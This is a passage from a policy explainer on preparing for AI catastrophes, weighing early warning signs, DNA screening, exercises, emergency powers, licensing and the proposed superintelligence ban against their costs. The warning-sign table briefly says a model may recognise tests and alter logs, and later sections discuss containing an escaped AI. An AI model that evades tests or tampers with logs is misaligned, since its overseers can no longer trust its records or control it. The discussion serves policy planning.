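| A developer's model gives too much help with hacking | The developer's tests before release | Yes, if the safeguards are ready and the company acts on doubt |
| Attacks that shut hospitals or power supplies | Tests such as Zero Energy, then real attacks | No. Replacing old systems takes longer than the notice |
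| An engineered pandemic | Tests of how much a model helps an amateur, or no sign before the outbreak | No. Deaths are irreversible, and stocks and factories take time |
| Loss of control of an AI system | Tests the model may recognise, and logs it may learn to alter | Not for monitoring, which has to be working before the sign can appear |

A late response to scams costs money, but planners can correct it. A bank that bought expensive defences against every imaginable fraud would waste much of the money, so it does better to watch what criminals actually do. Developers can also wait before imposing some limits on their own models, because they can test a model before anyone outside uses it. That no longer holds if they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

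Hospitals and power networks have arguably had their warning sign already. Zero Energy doesn't prove that an AI system could shut down a real hospital while a security team is watching, but managers who wait for that proof will probably get it from an attack on a hospital, and would then need months or years to catch up.

For a pandemic or a loss of control, a trigger based on the harm itself would come too late to be useful. Planners can still use earlier signs, such as a model's performance on separate steps toward the harm, and start with whatever takes longest to prepare. If even the earliest sign would come too late for a measure, they have to decide now whether to adopt it, but that doesn't make the measure worthwhile. For example, a permanent halt to advanced AI might take years to negotiate, so governments can't wait until the danger is close to consider it, but they still have to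 compare what it would prevent with what people would lose.

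## Which AI preparations are worth making now?

Planners can sort AI preparations by the decision rules that support them. Some measures have good expected value at almost any plausible chance of catastrophe, and planners would have little regret about them if the danger never came. Others make sense only to someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely or who puts avoiding the worst outcome first.

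| Measures | When they are worth adopting |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting, hospital and grid defences, DNA screening, exercises | Now, in most futures |
| Emergency powers, draft international agreements, plans to contain an AI system that escapes control | Prepare now, use only after a trigger |
| Open model releases, competition between regulators | Now if AI stays controllable, but they could do harm if it doesn't |
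| Licensing, a pause, a ban on superintelligence | If catastrophe is likely or its cost is enormous, or under maximin if the restriction works |

### Measures that help in most futures

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments should not base policy on extinction probabilities, proposed an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, and list four groups of measures:

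- **Broad social resilience**, such as protecting the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Foundations for good policy**, such as research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency from developers.
- **Defences that help whatever AI becomes**, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Measures that spread AI and its oversight more widely**, such as open model releases and several regulators instead of one. These help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

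They call everything except the last group "no regret". That is a slight exaggeration, since the money could have been spent on something else, but the regret is small.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly within years, disputes most of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But it endorses many of the same policies, including transparency rules, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation, and describes the other side as "maybe 75% allies". When people with such different forecasts support the same measure, a government can adopt it without deciding whose forecast is right.

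Resilience may also pay for itself even if no catastrophe occurs. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that AI accidents may become routine, so countries should compete on the benefits left after paying for the damage. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from advanced AI and loses 40 to accidents. A second country starts two years later with the same yearly gain but loses only 10. Its total net gain catches up with the first country's six years after the first started, and is larger from then on. These numbers are invented and Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical, but the argument gives a government that cares mainly about growth a reason to fund hospital defences.

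### What DNA screening costs and prevents

DNA screening has unusually detailed estimates of costs and benefits. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compared three policies with current practice over ten years:

| Policy | Average net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary code | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
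| Compulsory screening across the EU | €4.6 billion |

The benefits of compulsory screening are fewer accidents and attacks involving organisms made from purchased DNA. The costs include compliance and legitimate research that scientists delay, abandon or move abroad. RAND assumed that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, though some companies report about $20. It estimates that screening prevents €6 of losses for every €1 spent. Together with the net benefit, that implies costs of about €0.9 billion a year and prevented losses of about €5.5 billion.

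Those prevented losses come from a model of rare events, not from a count of attacks that screening stopped. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, helped pay for the study. But even if the model overstates the benefits fivefold, compulsory screening would still be worth its cost. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* cites a British analysis with a lower return, about £3.50 for every £1 spent, which also supports making screening compulsory.

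RAND's compulsory policy does so much better because, without it, someone with bad intentions can look for a supplier that doesn't check. The new US policy is closer to the middle option, since it applies only to federally funded buyers. If the European proportions held in the United States, it would provide about a quarter of the benefit of covering everyone. NTI wants Congress to close the gap by combining two bipartisan bills. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds unusual agreement among both parties and industry, and notes that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep American customers.

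Screening leaves other gaps. The US policy requires new benchtop machines to block unauthorised jobs, but 王 reports Gronvall's points that it doesn't cover machines already in laboratories and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. The policy also won't be fully in force until October 2027. These limits are a reason to start now, and to fund hospitals and vaccines as well.

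### What exercises cost

Exercises are much cheaper. Girven, a researcher at RAND, describes 52 two-hour sessions, in each of which officials, researchers and executives worked through one of nine AI crises. The sessions took over 1,400 player hours in total, which works out to about 13 people per session. Assuming a participant's time is worth $150 an hour, the series cost about $210,000 in time, plus the cost of designing and running the sessions.

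These preparations address the harm from a slow or confused response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which players took the roles of a president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists capabilities that the government would want, including better biological surveillance and early warning.

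There is little evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency. A post on the forum LessWrong, *You (Yes You) Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, reports anecdotally that some people found planning of this kind very helpful in a recent, smaller incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Still, an exercise that requires so little is worth holding if it finds even one serious flaw in a plan and somebody then fixes it.

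### Powers to prepare but not use

Other measures take few resources to prepare but could do great harm if a government used them at the wrong time. For example, a government might want the power to make a cloud company shut down servers running an escaped AI system. If officials misread the situation, they could cut off hospitals that use the same servers.

Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, compared with work on preventing that situation. Gruetzemacher proposes planning for containment, for neutralising the threat, and for infrastructure and institutions that can limit the damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends better protection for AI model weights, which would help prevent such an emergency as well.

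Countries could prepare agreements in the same way. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead governments to cooperate in ways they won't in normal times. Chatham House, the London institute that published it, suggests agreeing on "red lines" and attaching a ready-made procedure to each, such as sharing reports of AI-designed biological weapons. Governments could then act without waiting for a comprehensive treaty, though they would still need the political will.

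The danger is that officials will use a power because they have it. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who thought the first country to build very advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The players might have been right about the advantage, but a law that lets officials skip those procedures whenever they feel rushed gives very little protection against a mistake.

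Legislators can reduce this danger by settling the details while there is time to argue about them. The law should specify the trigger, who decides whether it has been met, how a company can appeal and when the power expires. Rules written just after a disaster can be far too broad. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version aimed at people who knowingly help someone commit a crime.

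### What "assume the worst" means

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) want national security leaders to be ready to change their strategy quickly, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. This proposal is milder than the title, which seems to mean that the United States should act as if catastrophe were certain. They observe that American presidents often saw the forces behind a crisis, such as the Arab uprisings or Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but hadn't planned for the most difficult ways events could unfold.

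So they mean keeping the ability to respond to the worst case, and using bad scenarios to find out what that requires. They also want to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", which suggests they don't want to restrict AI as if the worst case were already coming.

Their proposal belongs with exercises and draft powers, and the case for it doesn't depend on a high probability of disaster. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* argues on practical grounds that governments have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, goes a little further and says that uncertainty about superintelligence doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes. Most people could accept that too, but they would disagree about how much to spend on the precautions.

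### The case against extraordinary measures

Narayanan and Kapoor took up that question in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse.
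- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They don't reject such measures outright, but think each feature means a measure needs stronger justification. By this test, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is fairly mild. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it gives the government 30 days to review an advanced model before release, but developers can choose whether to take part. Compulsory licensing based on predicted dangers would be more extraordinary, even if a legislature passed it in the usual way.

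Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical objection concerns nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and the two think rivals can match the best models within months. To keep those models scarce, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access, and perhaps the research itself. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these restrictions, and a country that had relied on them would have few other defences.

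Narayanan and Kapoor would rather protect the likely targets, such as hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies. For years, software companies have repaired their systems using freely available automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same kind of help for these targets, including rewards for experts who report weaknesses.

This history is less reassuring now because the older tools found flaws, while the newest AI models can also exploit them, as the Zero Energy tests showed. Defenders can use such models too, but a hospital with no security staff may take months to install the repairs. A restriction that delays attackers by only a few months can therefore be useful. In the earlier hospital example, attacks cost the unprotected group £2 million a month, so a three-month delay would save it up to £6 million. Narayanan and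 Kapoor accept that extra time for defenders has value, but they object to treating scarcity as the main defence.

They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it requires money from legislators, cooperation between agencies and work by thousands of organisations, while an executive can restrict a few companies almost alone. This is a good account of why restriction is tempting, but it is also a problem for their own proposal, because a government that can't organise hospital defences won't get the benefits they expect from those defences.

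### The case for acting before the evidence is clear

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) thinks AI may be too unusual for this approach. He calls the original "normal technology" essay one of the best pieces written about AI and agrees that it fits much of the economic evidence, but he asks what happens if it is wrong. He notes that cars didn't turn themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses, while an AI system that helps build better AI could develop dangerous abilities that its makers didn't expect. The first country to reach that point might gain a lasting advantage. Thompson quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who forecasts a 60% chance that AI reaches this stage by 2028.

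Thompson concludes that this would justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants. This matters because a 30-day review and a permanent ban need very different amounts of evidence.

The AI Futures Project focuses on how to respond to a danger that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The project compares this uncertainty with early March 2020, when some commentators expected Covid-19 to keep spreading exponentially and others thought that very bad scenarios seldom happen. Waiting for certainty then was a mistake, and the project argues that people who are very unsure whether something is dangerous shouldn't act as if they were sure it was safe.

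The comparison with Covid is a good reply to anyone who would ignore the danger, but it doesn't show how much to give up to prepare for it. In March 2020 people had daily infection counts and records of earlier pandemics. The forecasters acknowledge that they chose an example in which the worriers were right, and they mention the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as one in which the worriers were wrong.

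The forecasters disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor most concretely about how widely AI should spread. Narayanan and Kapoor think many models and several regulators would leave society less exposed to a single failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. The forecasters reply that a government trying to cut off terrorists' money quickly would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Similarly, officials could shut down a dangerous model more easily if three companies ran it than if anyone could download it.

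Both examples are sound, but they concern different dangers. Variety helps against a flaw that many systems share, while concentration makes it easier to stop a system quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "cautiously" pursuing open releases while staying ready to change course. A legislature can change course on a regulator by abolishing it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It would make sense to test each model for dangerous abilities before an open release, and to hold it back if the results are worrying. The AI Futures Project doesn't ask for a ban on open models either. It would regulate the large companies first, because it expects them to reach dangerous capabilities first.

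The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) combines the two approaches. It recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening defences, and warns that developers should not use resilience as an excuse for risks they could have prevented. For any proposal, it suggests asking whether better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm or the lost benefits become permanent. By that test, a short delay to one capability is easier to justify than a general ban.

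### Licensing, a pause or a ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would:

- permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has working rules and a process for reviewing models
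- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems after the pause. The bill therefore combines licensing, a pause and a ban.

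Its supporters include employees of leading AI companies, whose reasons differ. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes this can defend an effective ban on expected-value grounds. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His reasoning is closer to maximin, because he would refuse the gamble even though he accepts that the gains could be immense.

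In the invented example, a full halt has the best expected value when the chance of the catastrophe-prone future is above 64%. If every loss in that future is 100 times larger, the threshold falls to about 1.8%. A person who thinks extinction is that much worse can therefore support a halt without being especially pessimistic about the odds. But both versions assume that the halt prevents 90% of the damage from an unprepared catastrophe, and the case for a halt is much weaker if developers can evade it.

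How much the public would give up also depends on the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A regulator could plausibly apply that to models already in use. The bill also includes systems that could disempower humanity. If the definition were limited to those, the public would give up much less, but someone would need a reliable way to test for that ability.

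A slowdown could be less drastic than a ban. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a negotiated slowdown between the United States and China. Even under this plan, economic growth would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. If AI is going to advance that fast, people could slow it down somewhat and still become richer at an unprecedented rate. If progress is slower than Kokotajlo expects, the same agreement would prevent less harm and might delay benefits that people need.

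### Restriction has worst cases too

The most obvious example is the delay to medical treatments. Adding a natural pandemic to the earlier example was enough to make maximin favour the resilience package over heavy restriction. Lost economic growth also leaves governments with less money for hospitals and other protection.

Restriction can also concentrate power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies may reduce misuse, but makes it easier for them to dominate everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor add that only researchers inside those companies would have the access they need to study the models' safety. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project answer that rules on the largest companies can reduce both dangers, because those companies are also the most likely to gain too much power. This argument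 supports limits on what leading developers may build more than it supports a licence that only they can afford.

Finally, a country that stops alone may leave a less careful rival in the lead. Sanders and Casar try to address this with international agreements, but their bill's pause would start before other countries agreed to any. The risk is smaller if the law covers most of the leading developers, or if rivals are further behind than Narayanan and Kapoor think. On Jackson's argument, losing the race also looks less disastrous in futures with many accidents and no decisive winner, but that is little reassurance if the rival loses control of its AI.

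### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a government has a budget of 100 and thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious incident and a 3% chance of the catastrophe-prone future. It is considering the measures below. All the figures are invented, and we assume the savings from different measures can be added together.

| Measure | Cost | Saved in an incident | Saved in a catastrophe | Expected saving |
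|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft emergency powers and standby contracts | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 80 |
| DNA screening, incident reporting and exercises | 20 | 0 | 3,000 | 90 |
| Defences for the most exposed hospitals and grids | 40 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Defences for other hospitals | 30 | 400 | 0 | 40 |
| Licensing of the most capable models | 20 | 0 | 10,000 | 300 |

Licensing does more harm than good if the public loses benefits worth 500 in every future, though it seems the best bargain when the government ignores those losses. The government should spend 90 on the measures that help now, 10 on the powers it holds in reserve, and nothing on licensing.

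Each share depends on a different assumption:

- **The 90 for measures that help now** depends on the chance of a serious incident. Defences for the other hospitals are worth their cost only if that chance is above 7.5%, and defences for the most exposed ones only if it is above 4%. At 5%, this share falls to 60.
- **The 10 for emergency powers** depends on whether officials can be trusted with them. If using the powers by mistake would cost 1,000, preparing them is a bad idea once the chance of such a mistake passes 7%.
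- **Licensing gets nothing** because the government puts the chance of the catastrophe-prone future at only 3%. Above about 5.3%, licensing should get 20, taken from the defences for other hospitals.

Under maximin, the government would license the models as long as the catastrophe-prone future remained the worst. It would have no reason to fund the hospital and grid defences, because in this example they save nothing in that future.
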